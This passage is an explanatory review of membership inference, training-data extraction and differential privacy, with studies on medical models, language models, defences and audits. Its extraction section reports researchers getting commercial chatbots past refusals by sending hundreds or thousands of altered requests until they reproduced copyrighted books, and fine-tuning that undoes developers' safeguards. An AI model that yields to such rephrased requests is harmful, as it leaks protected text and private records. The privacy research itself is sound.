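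The provider is in the best position to estimate the risk, because it has the training data and knows exactly how it built the model. It may not need reference models to estimate the overall risk. In *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, Dodd and Shilov (2025) predicted how well the likelihood-ratio attack would do using only the target model's losses on training and test data. Across ten kinds of image model and four datasets, their typical error was 3.6 percentage points. That is precise enough to compare leaky models with safer ones, but too coarse to distinguish a model from which an attack would identify 0.5% of members from one where it would identify 2%. The estimate also doesn't show which patients are at risk.

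### Why average accuracy is a poor score

For years, researchers scored these attacks by accuracy, the share of correct answers when half the records tested are from the training data. Carlini and colleagues use two imaginary attacks to show why this score can mislead. The first identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses for everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time for any user. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, but the first exposes 1,000 people in a database of a million, while the second is practically useless.

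They proposed instead reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as the share of members an attacker can find while wrongly flagging at most one non-member in 1,000. Random guessing would find 0.1%. When they rescored earlier attacks this way on CIFAR-10, the ranking changed completely.

| Attack | Accuracy | Members found at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
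| One loss cut-off for all records | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Reference models plus a trained classifier | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| A separate cut-off for each record | 56.3% | 1.7% |
| Flagging only unusual records | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| Likelihood ratio | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The least accurate attack was the second best at confidently identifying members, the records used in training, because it was not designed to classify ordinary records well. The new likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, found 27.6% of members on CIFAR-100 and 1.4% on a small language model trained on Wikipedia text.

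This paper changed both the attack and how researchers measure its success, so defences that had looked safe against older attacks needed testing again. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) still describes LiRA as the main benchmark for new methods.

The newer measure also has limits. In a test with 25,000 non-members, a false positive rate of 0.1% means 25 false positives, which researchers can count reasonably well. They also often report a rate of 0.001%, which means a quarter of one false positive. Researchers can average over many models, but an attacker has only one target. Jebreel and Sánchez found that the cut-offs needed for the 0.001% rate varied widely between models.

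### How often is an accusation right?

As with the melanoma model, precision depends on how common the real cases are, so an attack can make mostly false accusations if few of the candidates were in the training data. Let π be the share of candidates who were members, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. Then

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Suppose an attack has a true positive rate of 1% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the attacker tries it on 100,000 people.

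| Members among the candidates | Correct accusations | False accusations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 500 | 50 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 90 | 53% |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 99 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 1% |

The attack in every row multiplies the odds of membership by 10, so the final odds depend on the starting odds. For a study of a rare disease, the starting odds are tiny if the attacker tests everyone in a city, but much higher if the attacker already knows that the target attended the clinic that ran the study. Someone with a specific suspicion about one person may therefore learn more than someone searching for victims at random.

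Most early research ignored this problem. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, proposed a score based on precision for cases where members are rare. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) still found prominent papers that claimed serious privacy risks on the basis of evenly split tests. It also criticizes most papers for using graphs that hide the few high-precision results that matter.

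An attacker can raise precision, the share of flagged candidates that really were in the training data, by flagging fewer candidates. On CIFAR-10, LiRA found 8.4% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate. If one candidate in 100 was a member, that gives a precision of only 46%. At a 0.001% false positive rate, LiRA found only 2.2% of members, but its precision rises to 96%.

That calculation assumes that the attacker can hit the 0.001% target for false positives. Researchers usually set the cut-off using the target model's own training data, which a real attacker doesn't have. Jebreel and Sánchez instead set it using reference models, and attacked CIFAR-10 models trained with standard methods to limit overfitting. The actual false positive rate averaged 0.033% and varied greatly between models. Precision averaged 91% when one candidate in ten was in the training data, and 67% when one in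 100 was. It was far lower for some models, and an attacker couldn't tell which ones.

Better training also reduced the number of people the attack could find. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, with the cut-off set in the researchers' favour, the true positive rate fell from 10.3% to 2.7% when the developers used methods against overfitting, and to 0.5% when they also started from a model pre-trained on other images. Accuracy on new photographs also rose, from 93.6% to 97%. These were ordinary photographs, though, and a hospital's rare cases may be harder to protect.

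The people at risk can also change when a provider retrains its model. Jebreel and Sánchez found that the lists of records flagged at very low false positive rates overlapped little between training runs, although a ranking of records by vulnerability was more stable. A provider that deleted the flagged patients' records and retrained might expose other patients.

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) conclude in *Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* that membership inference is a weak threat to predictive models under realistic conditions. They count an attack as effective only if it reaches 95% precision when one candidate in ten is a member, works on accurate and well-trained models, and uses reasonable resources. They also argue that an attacker can infer a missing attribute with certainty only if the training data covers the whole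 population, in which case everyone is already known to be a member. Otherwise, the matching record might belong to someone else.

Jebreel and Sánchez's review is a useful corrective to alarming accuracy figures, but some of its conditions are too strict. It rates any attack that needs two or more extra models as computationally demanding, even if each takes six minutes to train. Its argument about matching records is weak for detailed medical histories, because few people have identical ones. The review also requires certainty, but an insurer looking for customers to investigate might act on a 60% chance, and they accept that uncertain results can still provide such targets.

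An attack with low precision can also harm people whose data was never used. If an attack on a model trained on HIV patients has 9% precision, about ten of every eleven people it names were not in the training data. The provider can truthfully say that the attack is unreliable, but those people can still be harmed if an employer believes the result.

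## How much can these attacks recover from real systems?

How much an attack can recover depends mostly on the kind of system. Attacks on medical models can single out a few patients with high confidence, even when they do little better than guessing for everyone else. Attacks on large language models rarely establish whether a particular document was in the training data, but some of these models can reproduce whole books. The most exposed systems may be language models that a company has fine-tuned on its private records.

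### Medical models and individual patients

Many high-risk systems resemble a hospital's diagnostic model more than a chatbot. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) tested membership inference on models trained with seven clinical datasets, including chest X-rays, mammograms, heart traces and emergency department records. They guarded against overfitting, and their models diagnosed nearly as well as published ones. Their attacker already has the patient's record, sees only the model's confidence in its answers and needs 1 to 16 queries per record. The researchers tested all patients, not just those who looked vulnerable.

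For each dataset, the researchers trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. This let them calculate an AUC for each record, which measures how well the attack distinguishes models trained with that record from models trained without it. With the invented figures used earlier for the triage model, the AUC would be 0.64 for the chest pain patient and 0.998 for the diver.

Averaged over all records, the attack performed close to guessing. But it worked very well on a small group of patients in every dataset, and larger models exposed more of them. On a set of about 16,500 skin images, the attack reached an AUC of 0.95 or more on no images with the smallest model and on 1 in 10,000 with a bigger network of the same type. With a vision transformer, a much larger design, it reached that level on 1 in 1,000 images when the model processed them at 64 pixels wide and 1 in 10 at 128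 pixels. The 128-pixel model was also much better at diagnosis, so a provider that chose the safest model would get worse diagnoses.

Knolle and colleagues call an AUC of 0.95 or more near-perfect, which is a slight overstatement. Suppose the attack's signal follows bell curves of equal width for models trained with and without a patient's record. At an AUC of 0.95, an attacker who accepts a false positive rate of 0.1% would then recognise the patient in only about 22% of the models trained on their record. If one candidate in 100 was in the data, about 69% of the attacker's positive identifications would be correct. That is still a serious risk for someone whose record reveals a cancer diagnosis, and the risk is higher for patients with an AUC closer to 1.

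The emergency department data are the closest match to the triage model. They cover about 418,000 visits by 201,000 patients to a Boston hospital, and the models used 64 facts about each visit to predict whether the patient would be admitted. The attack was generally weaker when the attacker knew only 20 of those facts, such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, but some patients remained highly exposed. A relative who sat with the patient during triage might know most of these details.

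Some groups were also more exposed than others. Patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, appeared more than twice as often among the most exposed 1% of emergency records as in the full dataset. Black patients appeared 31% more often and cancer patients 18% more often. In the mammography data, images with findings suspicious of cancer appeared nearly 13 times as often as expected, even though the models only estimated breast density and never received tumour labels. Most of these groups were small, which fits the explanation that models memorise unusual records.

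The researchers also attacked two published chest X-ray models, using a third published model as their only reference. The attack required no training and ran on an ordinary computer. The AUC was 0.61 for one model and 0.65 for the other. But the members came from one hospital and the non-members from another. A model may be more confident about X-rays from its own hospital, including ones it never trained on, so the attack may partly have detected the hospital. Knolle and colleagues acknowledge the difference but argue that a real attacker would encounter it too. That is reasonable if the attacker wants to know where someone received treatment, but it makes the result weaker evidence that the models memorised individual X-rays.

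A successful attack doesn't always harm a patient. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) points out that learning only that a record was in the training data may reveal little if the data are de-identified. The danger is greater when the details that reveal membership also identify one person, as a unique diagnosis might.

### Shopping records and synthetic patients

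Credit scoring uses tables of customer data. Jebreel and Sánchez attacked models trained on a common research benchmark of this type, which contains about 197,000 shopping records. They used one query per record and 256 reference models, and did not select vulnerable customers. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, with the cut-off set in the attacker's favour, the attack identified 4.5% of the training records. When they trained the models with standard methods against overfitting, this fell to 0.8%, and the models' accuracy fell from 94.9% to 93.2%.

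Those figures may understate the risk for a bank. Carlini and colleagues considered the shopping dataset a poor guide to realistic privacy risks because its records are simple. A credit file with an unusual combination of income, debts and missed payments may be easier to recognise. The figures are also averages, and in the medical study averages hid the most vulnerable patients.

The same caution applies to synthetic data, which hospitals can share in place of real records. *An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings* tested two synthetic data generators on four diseases. Membership inference had an AUC between 0.496 and 0.502, so on average it was no better than guessing. A few patients with very unusual histories could still be exposed without noticeably changing that average.

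### The dispute over large language models

Pretraining, the first stage of training a large language model, uses an enormous collection of text, and developers usually go through most of it only about once. Each document therefore tends to leave a weaker trace than a patient's record leaves in a small medical model.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five attacks on Pythia, a family of open research models with up to 12 billion parameters. The attacks used the probabilities that a model assigned to the words of a text, and four of them needed only one query per text. The texts were ordinary samples from Pythia's training data and from material its developers had held back from training. The AUC stayed below 0.6 for every type of text except computer code, where it reached about 0.72.

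The researchers found that models trained for more rounds on the same data were easier to attack, which supports the explanation that one round leaves little trace. The distinction between members and non-members was also unclear. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in a held-back Wikipedia text also appeared in the training data. When the researchers changed a few words in a training text, the attacks confidently classified it as new. An attack could therefore miss a slightly reworded medical letter even if the model had retained its contents.

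Other researchers had reported much better results, but *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that their test sets were flawed. One popular test used Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages from after 2023 as non-members. Anyone can tell many of these apart by their dates and vocabulary, without access to the model. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best published attack found 43.2% of the members, while a program that only counted words found 94.7%.

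Das and colleagues beat the best published attacks in this way on all eight test sets. On a set of scientific papers, they guessed that a paper was a member if everything it cited dated from before 2022. This found 10.6% of the members with no false positives, while the best attack found 5.9% at a 1% false positive rate. The earlier successes can therefore no longer count as evidence that the attacks work, though these findings don't prove that they fail.

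A fairer test needs members and non-members from the same source. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) created one using a copy of a model saved partway through training. Members were texts the model had already processed, and non-members were texts still waiting in the shuffled queue. Programs given only the texts could no longer tell the two groups apart. Six published attacks did no better on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The margin of error on each AUC was about ±0.025, so the test can't rule out a very small effect.

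None of those six attacks used reference models trained for the purpose, so they might have been too weak. To test this, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) pretrained more than 4,000 models on ordinary web text in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. Their attacker knows the target's design, has similar data and can train 128 reference models. The attack beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions, and larger models were not consistently more vulnerable.

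The attack worked better when the researchers repeated the training data. Against a model with 44 million parameters, its AUC was 0.620 after one round of training on the full dataset and 0.744 after two rounds on half of it, with the same total amount of training.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, gave the attacker an even better comparison. They repeated the final 50 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model with published data and training instructions. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one from each pair to insert into the training data. The original model, trained without the inserted documents, served as a nearly perfect reference that no real attacker would have.

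| Study | Parameters | Reference available to the attacker | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 70 million to 2.8 billion | None | 0.49–0.51 |
| Duan and colleagues | 70 million to 12 billion | None or one other model | Below 0.6, except for code |
| Hayes and colleagues | 10 million to 1 billion | 128 models trained on similar data | 0.55–0.70 |
| Banaei and colleagues | 1 billion | The same model without the inserted documents | 0.77 |

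Even with that reference, the attack found only 3.8% of the documents the model had seen once, at a false positive rate of 1%. A refined score raised this to 8.8%, and a separate cut-off for each type of text raised it to 31.4%. Separate cut-offs help because training on some scientific papers makes a model better at predicting others. This general improvement, measured on papers the researchers never inserted, was nearly twice as large as the improvement that came from a paper's own presence in the data.

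Repetition made documents much easier to detect. At the same false positive rate, the attack caught most scientific papers that had appeared between four and eight times. The effect of documents from early in this training stage faded to at most about a fifth of its peak by the end. A later stage that taught the model to follow instructions left 89% of the average effect in place.

Testing several documents together is far more effective than testing one. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues had already argued in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) that attacks on large models work only this way. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that a model had trained on a collection when they used their nearly perfect reference. They needed 87 when the reference was an earlier published version of the model, which a real attacker could download.

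A newspaper with thousands of articles could therefore gather strong evidence even if no single article was conclusive. In principle, the same applies to a patient whose hospital file contains dozens of letters. But the attacker would need those letters and similar ones that were definitely not in the training data.

### How much text can language models reproduce?

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) credits 2021 work on GPT-2, an early language model, with showing that such models can repeat training text word for word. In 2023, researchers got ChatGPT to do the same with simple, repetitive prompts, as Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recount in *Extracting books from production language models*. ChatGPT was already a commercial product, and the prompts got around its safeguards.

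The standard test uses a passage of 100 tokens from the training data. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens and checks whether it produces the next 50, about 38 words, exactly. This measures what the model has memorized, and an attacker who doesn't already have the passage might recover much less.

The result also depends on how testers count extractable passages. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) measured how much of *The Great Gatsby* could be extracted from Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. When the model always chose the most likely next token, it reproduced 7.24% of the passages. When the researchers instead used the model's probabilities to count passages it had a realistic chance of producing, the figure was 20.91%. The second figure better represents the risk from an attacker who can try many times.

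Later models retained much more of some books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3 family had memorised about ten times as much of certain books as its researchers' worst-case estimate. They also got Llama 3.1 70B to reproduce nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book from a short opening passage. This required control over how the model's output words are selected, which anyone who downloads an open model has. *Memorization* (2025) found that Llama models retain popular books better, probably because the training data contains more copies of them.

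Users of commercial models have less control, but Ahmed and colleagues recovered long texts from them in August and September 2025. They had only the ordinary paid interface, which returned text without probabilities. They gave each model the opening words of a book, then repeatedly asked it to continue. Two models refused at first, so they sent many altered versions of the first request until one worked. These are the results for the first *Harry Potter* book.

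| Model | Altered requests before it complied | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The measure counts only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, so coincidence can't explain the matches. But each figure comes from a single run with settings the researchers had tuned for that model, so the table doesn't reliably rank the four companies. They tried 13 books, and chose most of them because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them. In most experiments on books still in copyright, they recovered 10% or less. Newer models have replaced these four and may behave differently. The researchers warned the companies in September 2025, and three months later the method still worked on some of the systems.

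Extracting a bestseller is very different from extracting a patient's letter, because the web contains many copies of the bestseller and the attacker knows how it begins. Hayes and colleagues tested a model with 140 million parameters that had been trained on ordinary web texts, using each text once. Of the 1,000 texts that their attack ranked as most likely to be training data, 713 were. But even the easiest of these to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An attacker may therefore be able to detect that a text was in the training data without having a practical way to recover it.

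### Fine-tuning on private records

A hospital that wants software to summarise its letters would probably buy access to an existing language model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on the hospital's own letters. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* explains that fine-tuning is riskier than pretraining for the people in the data because it uses far fewer records and often goes through them several times, so each record has more influence on the model. The paper notes that LoRA, a method that uses less computation because it trains only a small set of added parameters, may reduce memorisation.

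*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) tested whether an attacker could recover phone numbers from fine-tuned models. The attacker knew the text that came before each number and let the model complete it. The paper found a significant risk even for numbers that appeared only once in the fine-tuning data, and repetition increased the risk. The model's confidence also helped the attacker judge which completions were correct.

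Phone numbers are a convenient target because they have a fixed format and often follow predictable words. The experiment is therefore less informative about free text, such as a doctor's description of a symptom. But hospital letters contain many similar details, including dates of birth and insurance numbers, and many letters follow a template that an attacker could guess.

Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce text from its pretraining data. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) fine-tuned GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models and tested whether they would reproduce copyrighted books. On one measure, recall of *Gone Girl* rose to more than five times the baseline for all three, and recall of *Life of Pi* rose more than tenfold for GPT. The original developer's safeguards may therefore fail after another company fine-tunes the model. Fine-tuning on hospital letters might not have the same effect,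 but if it did, a provider that tested only for leaks of its own letters would miss the problem.

### Use outside research

All the attacks described so far are experiments by researchers. They show what is possible under stated conditions, but they can't show how often anyone attacks a working system to learn about the people in its training data.

Courts have already considered extraction, though of published works rather than personal records. Ahmed and colleagues describe a German case, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, in which the court found that both the extracted text and the version memorised inside a model can infringe copyright. That ruling was under appeal when they wrote. In two American cases, the judges noted that the plaintiffs had not presented compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their works to a legally significant extent.

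Malicious membership inference would be much harder to notice than a leaked book. A query about one plausible patient would look like an ordinary request in the hospital's logs, and the victim would have no reason to complain. A lack of reported incidents would therefore be weak evidence that such attacks don't happen.

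## What do defences guarantee, and what do they cost?

A provider may never notice that someone is probing its model for training data, so it has to limit in advance what an attack could reveal. Most defences reduce leakage in practice, but the provider can find out how well they work only by attacking the protected model. Differential privacy instead sets a proven limit on how much any one record can affect the finished model. The limit holds against every attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. But achieving it usually makes the model less accurate, and the limit can be so loose that it rules out almost nothing.

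### Practical defences

The simplest defence is to remove duplicates, since each extra copy of a record trains the model on it again. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) found that this lowers leakage, but near-copies can remain. In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers planted ten copies of a passage in a model's training data, and a membership attack reached an AUC of 0.90. When they replaced about a third of each copy, so that no two were the same, the AUC was still 0.68, compared with 0.59 for a single copy. Software that looks only for exact repeats would miss a hospital letter that a doctor had copied and updated. Removing duplicates also does little to protect a secret that appears only once. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) warned that deduplication alone is not enough to remove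 data such as medical records and bank passwords.

Limiting overfitting protects more people, often with little or no loss of accuracy. In Jebreel and Sánchez's CIFAR-100 tests, methods against overfitting cut the attack's true positive rate from 15.8% to 3.1%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while accuracy fell from 69.3% to 68.2%. Also starting from a pre-trained model cut the true positive rate to 2.4% and raised accuracy to 83.6%. However, *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) found that models which perform well on new data can still expose outliers and mislabelled records, so the diver with decompression sickness would probably remain at risk.

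Providers can also make the model's output less informative. The triage model, for example, could return only a priority, without its confidence. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) showed that this is a weak defence. The attacker submits slightly altered versions of a record and checks how often the answer changes. Answers tend to be more stable for records from the training data, so the attacker can still learn some of what the confidence would have revealed.

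These label-only attacks usually need many queries, but *OSLO* (2024) introduced one that needs a single query, and the attacks on medical models described earlier needed between 1 and 16. A query limit therefore slows a search through thousands of people but can't stop someone who wants to know about one neighbour.

Language model providers can block any output that copies training text word for word. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that does this perfectly, then got around it by asking for the text in a slightly different style. Such a filter can therefore still let through sensitive information, such as a patient's diagnosis, if it is in capital letters or has two words swapped.

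Providers can easily overestimate all these defences if they look only at averages. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* gives the extreme example of a "defence" that reveals whether one particular person was in the data and nothing about anyone else. With a large dataset, it would pass the usual tests. Real models can come close to this extreme. On CIFAR-10, an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% identified about 4% of training images overall, but it detected the most exposed image 99.9% of the time when that image was in the training data.

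The same researchers tested five practical defences using planted records that imitated the most exposed ones. One defence, which trains the final model only on synthetic images, had looked the most private of the five on average, but the attack still found 72% of the planted records. Synthetic data can evidently carry traces of individual records from the model that helped generate it.

### How differential privacy works

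Two datasets are neighbours if they differ by one record, such as the triage data with and without the diver. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, give the standard definition. A training method is differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set of possible outcomes E,

P(outcome in E when training on D) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome in E when training on D′) + δ

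The outcome is the trained model. E could be all models that give the diver priority one with more than 95% confidence. If ε is 0.1, including the diver's record can make such a model at most about 10% more likely. If ε is 1, it can make it at most about 2.7 times as likely, and if ε is 8, almost 3,000 times. If ε and δ were both zero, no record could make any difference, so the model couldn't learn anything.

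The small number δ allows for rare failures of this limit. It has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. Otherwise, a method that published each patient's record with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would count as private with δ = 0.00001, even though it would expose about two people in a dataset of 200,000.

Ordinary training works through the data in batches. For each record in a batch, it calculates a gradient, which describes how to adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss on that record. It then updates the model using the batch's average gradient. The usual private method, DP-SGD, adds three steps.

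1. **Clip each record's influence.** The provider sets a maximum length for gradients and shrinks any that exceed it. If the maximum is 1, a chest pain patient's gradient of length 0.5 stays the same, while the diver's gradient of length 20 shrinks to 1.
2. **Add noise.** The software adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to the total before updating the model. The noise is in proportion to the clipping limit, so it can hide the largest contribution any single record could make.
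3. **Count the privacy spent.** Every update reveals a little more about the data, so the software keeps a running total and stops training before it exceeds the chosen ε. An update costs less privacy if its batch is a small random sample, because any given record will probably not be in it.

Differential privacy's guarantee applies to whatever the provider counts as one record. If each emergency department visit is one record, the ε for a patient who came 20 times can be up to 20 times as high. Experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) therefore considered what counts as a record essential information, alongside ε and δ. Differential privacy also doesn't hide general patterns, such as the link between genes and warfarin doses.

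### What the proof rules out

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let E be all the models for which an attack would conclude that the diver was in the training data. The probability of E is the true positive rate if he was in the data and the false positive rate if he wasn't. As *That which we call private* (2019) states, this means that

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

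The table applies this formula at a false positive rate of 0.1%. It leaves out δ, which at 0.00001 would add only 0.001 percentage points. The last column shows the highest possible chance that an accusation is right if one candidate in 100 was in the training data.

| ε | e^ε | Highest true positive rate | Highest precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% | 6.9% |
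| 4 | 55 | 5.5% | 36% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 298%, so no limit | 91% |

At ε = 1, the attacker learns very little about anyone. The formula's limit on the attacker's true positive rate reaches 100% at an ε of about 6.9, so at ε = 8 it rules out nothing.

A high ε can make the protection look weaker than it is. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) explains that a DP-SGD training run satisfies many pairs of ε and δ, and that reporting only one discards information. The paper recommends a summary based on the bell curve. If a training run fits that curve, ε = 8 with δ = 0.00001 limits the true positive rate to about 8% at the same false positive rate. This limit is much weaker than the 0.27% at ε = 1, but it still restricts what an attacker can learn.

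In tests, attacks often do even worse. *DIME* (2026) tested five attacks on an image generator trained on 1,000 portraits of celebrities. Without differential privacy, the attacks identified between 10% and 22% of the training set's members at a false positive rate of 1%. With it, none identified more than 1.8%, whether ε was 1, 4 or 10. The paper calls this a complete defence, which is too strong, since the failure of five attacks doesn't rule out a better one.

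One reason for such results is that the definition allows for an attacker who knows every record except one. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) considers an attacker who knows only that the training data was a random half of a larger pool. It proves that a method with no finite ε can still limit this attacker to being right two-thirds of the time. This is reassuring about attacks by outsiders, but less so when the attacker has already seen most of the records, as a hospital employee might have.

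Adding noise during training can protect data well in practice even when the mathematical guarantee is meaningless. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* tested a DP-SGD model with 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and an ε of more than 100 million. The practical defences with similar accuracy exposed at least 5.5 times as many planted records. A provider could reasonably use DP-SGD this way, but it shouldn't advertise the result as mathematically guaranteed privacy.

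Providers could also set the amount of noise by deciding how much attack success to allow, instead of choosing an ε. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (2024) found that this takes much less noise than choosing an ε for the same level of risk. It warns against targeting an average measure of attack success, because attacks might then succeed more often at the low false positive rates that matter most.

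### Audits measure leakage from below

A proof gives an upper bound on leakage, and an audit gives a lower bound. The auditor plants a record that is easy to memorise, such as a photograph with the wrong label. They then train many models with the record and many without it, and try to tell the two groups apart. The results give

ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate)

Because the rates come from a limited number of models, the auditor uses the lowest true positive rate and the highest false positive rate that are compatible with the results. For example, suppose an attack flags 120 of 200 models trained with the record and 10 of 200 trained without it. The measured rates are 60% and 5%, but the 95% confidence intervals extend down to 53% for the first and up to 9% for the second. From these two limits, the auditor concludes that ε is at least about 1.8.

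*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) explains that if an audit's lower bound exceeds the ε the provider claims, the proof or the software must be wrong. Audits are therefore useful even to a provider that trusts the mathematics. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) found programming errors this way that earlier audits had missed.

A low result is much harder to interpret, because even if an attack classified all 400 models correctly, the calculation above would give a lower bound of only about 4. Some auditors get higher bounds by assuming that the leakage follows a bell curve.

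Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, audited models with a proven ε of 10, using only the finished model's answers. They measured an ε of 6.48 for a model that reads handwritten digits and 4.96 for a CIFAR-10 model. Because ε is an exponent, an ε of 10 lets one record change a probability by a factor of 22,000, while 4.96 corresponds to a factor of about 140. The researchers gave the attacker an unusual advantage by choosing starting parameters that made leakage easier to detect.

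Some published audits have overstated the lower bound by trying many cut-offs and reporting the one that gave the highest result. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) corrected for this. In one comparison, the corrected bound was 74% lower at a proven ε of 1 and 12% lower at a proven ε of 10. The gap between the proven ε and the audited lower bound may therefore be wider than earlier studies suggested, especially for strict guarantees.

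The gap nearly closes when the auditor can watch every update during training, according to *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*. The proofs allow for an attacker with that much access, so the gap is probably due largely to outsiders seeing less. A hospital that publishes only the finished triage model is probably safer than the model's ε suggests. But nobody has proved how much safer, and better attacks could narrow the gap.

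A provider could also lower its audit results without making its patients much safer. Modi and colleagues added a filter to DP-SGD that removes up to 10% of the data during training, starting with the most unusual records. The proven ε stayed the same, but in two of their setups the measured ε fell to about zero at almost every level they tested. They acknowledge that either the models are safer than the proof shows or the audits are missing something. A filter like this might also remove the diver from the triage data, along with other patients whose cases doctors find hardest. In their tests, the harm to minority groups was mild if the groups were large enough or the filter removed few records.

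### The price in accuracy

The noise that hides individual records also hides some of what a model should learn. One example is VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters that Google trained with differential privacy from the start, with an ε of at most 2. *VaultGemma* (2025) compares it with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2, from 2019.

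| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google concludes that private training currently produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. But Google also tested VaultGemma, its privately trained model, on about a million passages from the training data and found no sign that it had memorised any, whereas all the other Gemma models had memorised some.

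VaultGemma's guarantee covers only sequences of 1,024 tokens, not whole documents or people. A document could appear in the training data up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. For a passage with seven copies, ε could be as high as 14, which by the simple formula gives no useful guarantee.

Differential privacy can also make language models less truthful. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an older model on Wikipedia articles that weren't in its original training data. They asked it to write about the same topics and checked its claims against the articles. For articles about AI, 37.7% of the claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with differential privacy at ε = 16, and 31.6% at ε = 8. The figure before fine-tuning was 32.9%, so at ε = 8 the model had apparently learned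 nothing useful about these topics, and it made up false facts instead of leaving out the ones it was missing.

A fact had to appear several times before the privately trained models learned it. This is how differential privacy should work, since a fact found in only one record may be someone's secret. But it makes the method poorly suited to a system meant to learn about rare diseases from a handful of patients.

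In medical imaging, the loss depends heavily on what the model learned before private training. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise five findings on chest X-rays, using 591,884 images from five datasets. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Starting point | Without privacy | ε of at most 1 |
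|---|---|---|
| No earlier training | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Labelled everyday photographs | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Unlabelled web images | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Other chest X-rays | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Other chest X-rays, with differential privacy | 0.84 | 0.77 |

Starting from a model trained on other chest X-rays reduced the loss to 5 points, but that would still matter to patients. Recall fell from 81.0% to 77.9% and specificity from 78.1% to 72.1%. The private model would therefore miss 31 more of every 1,000 cases of a finding and raise 60 more false alarms for every 1,000 X-rays without it. Fine-tuning with LoRA cut the loss of AUROC by about half on the two datasets where the researchers tried it.

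The X-rays used for pretraining also came from patients, and ordinary pretraining leaves them unprotected. The last row shows what is lost when they are protected too, with an ε of about 8. A provider that advertises an ε below 1 should therefore state whose data that figure covers.

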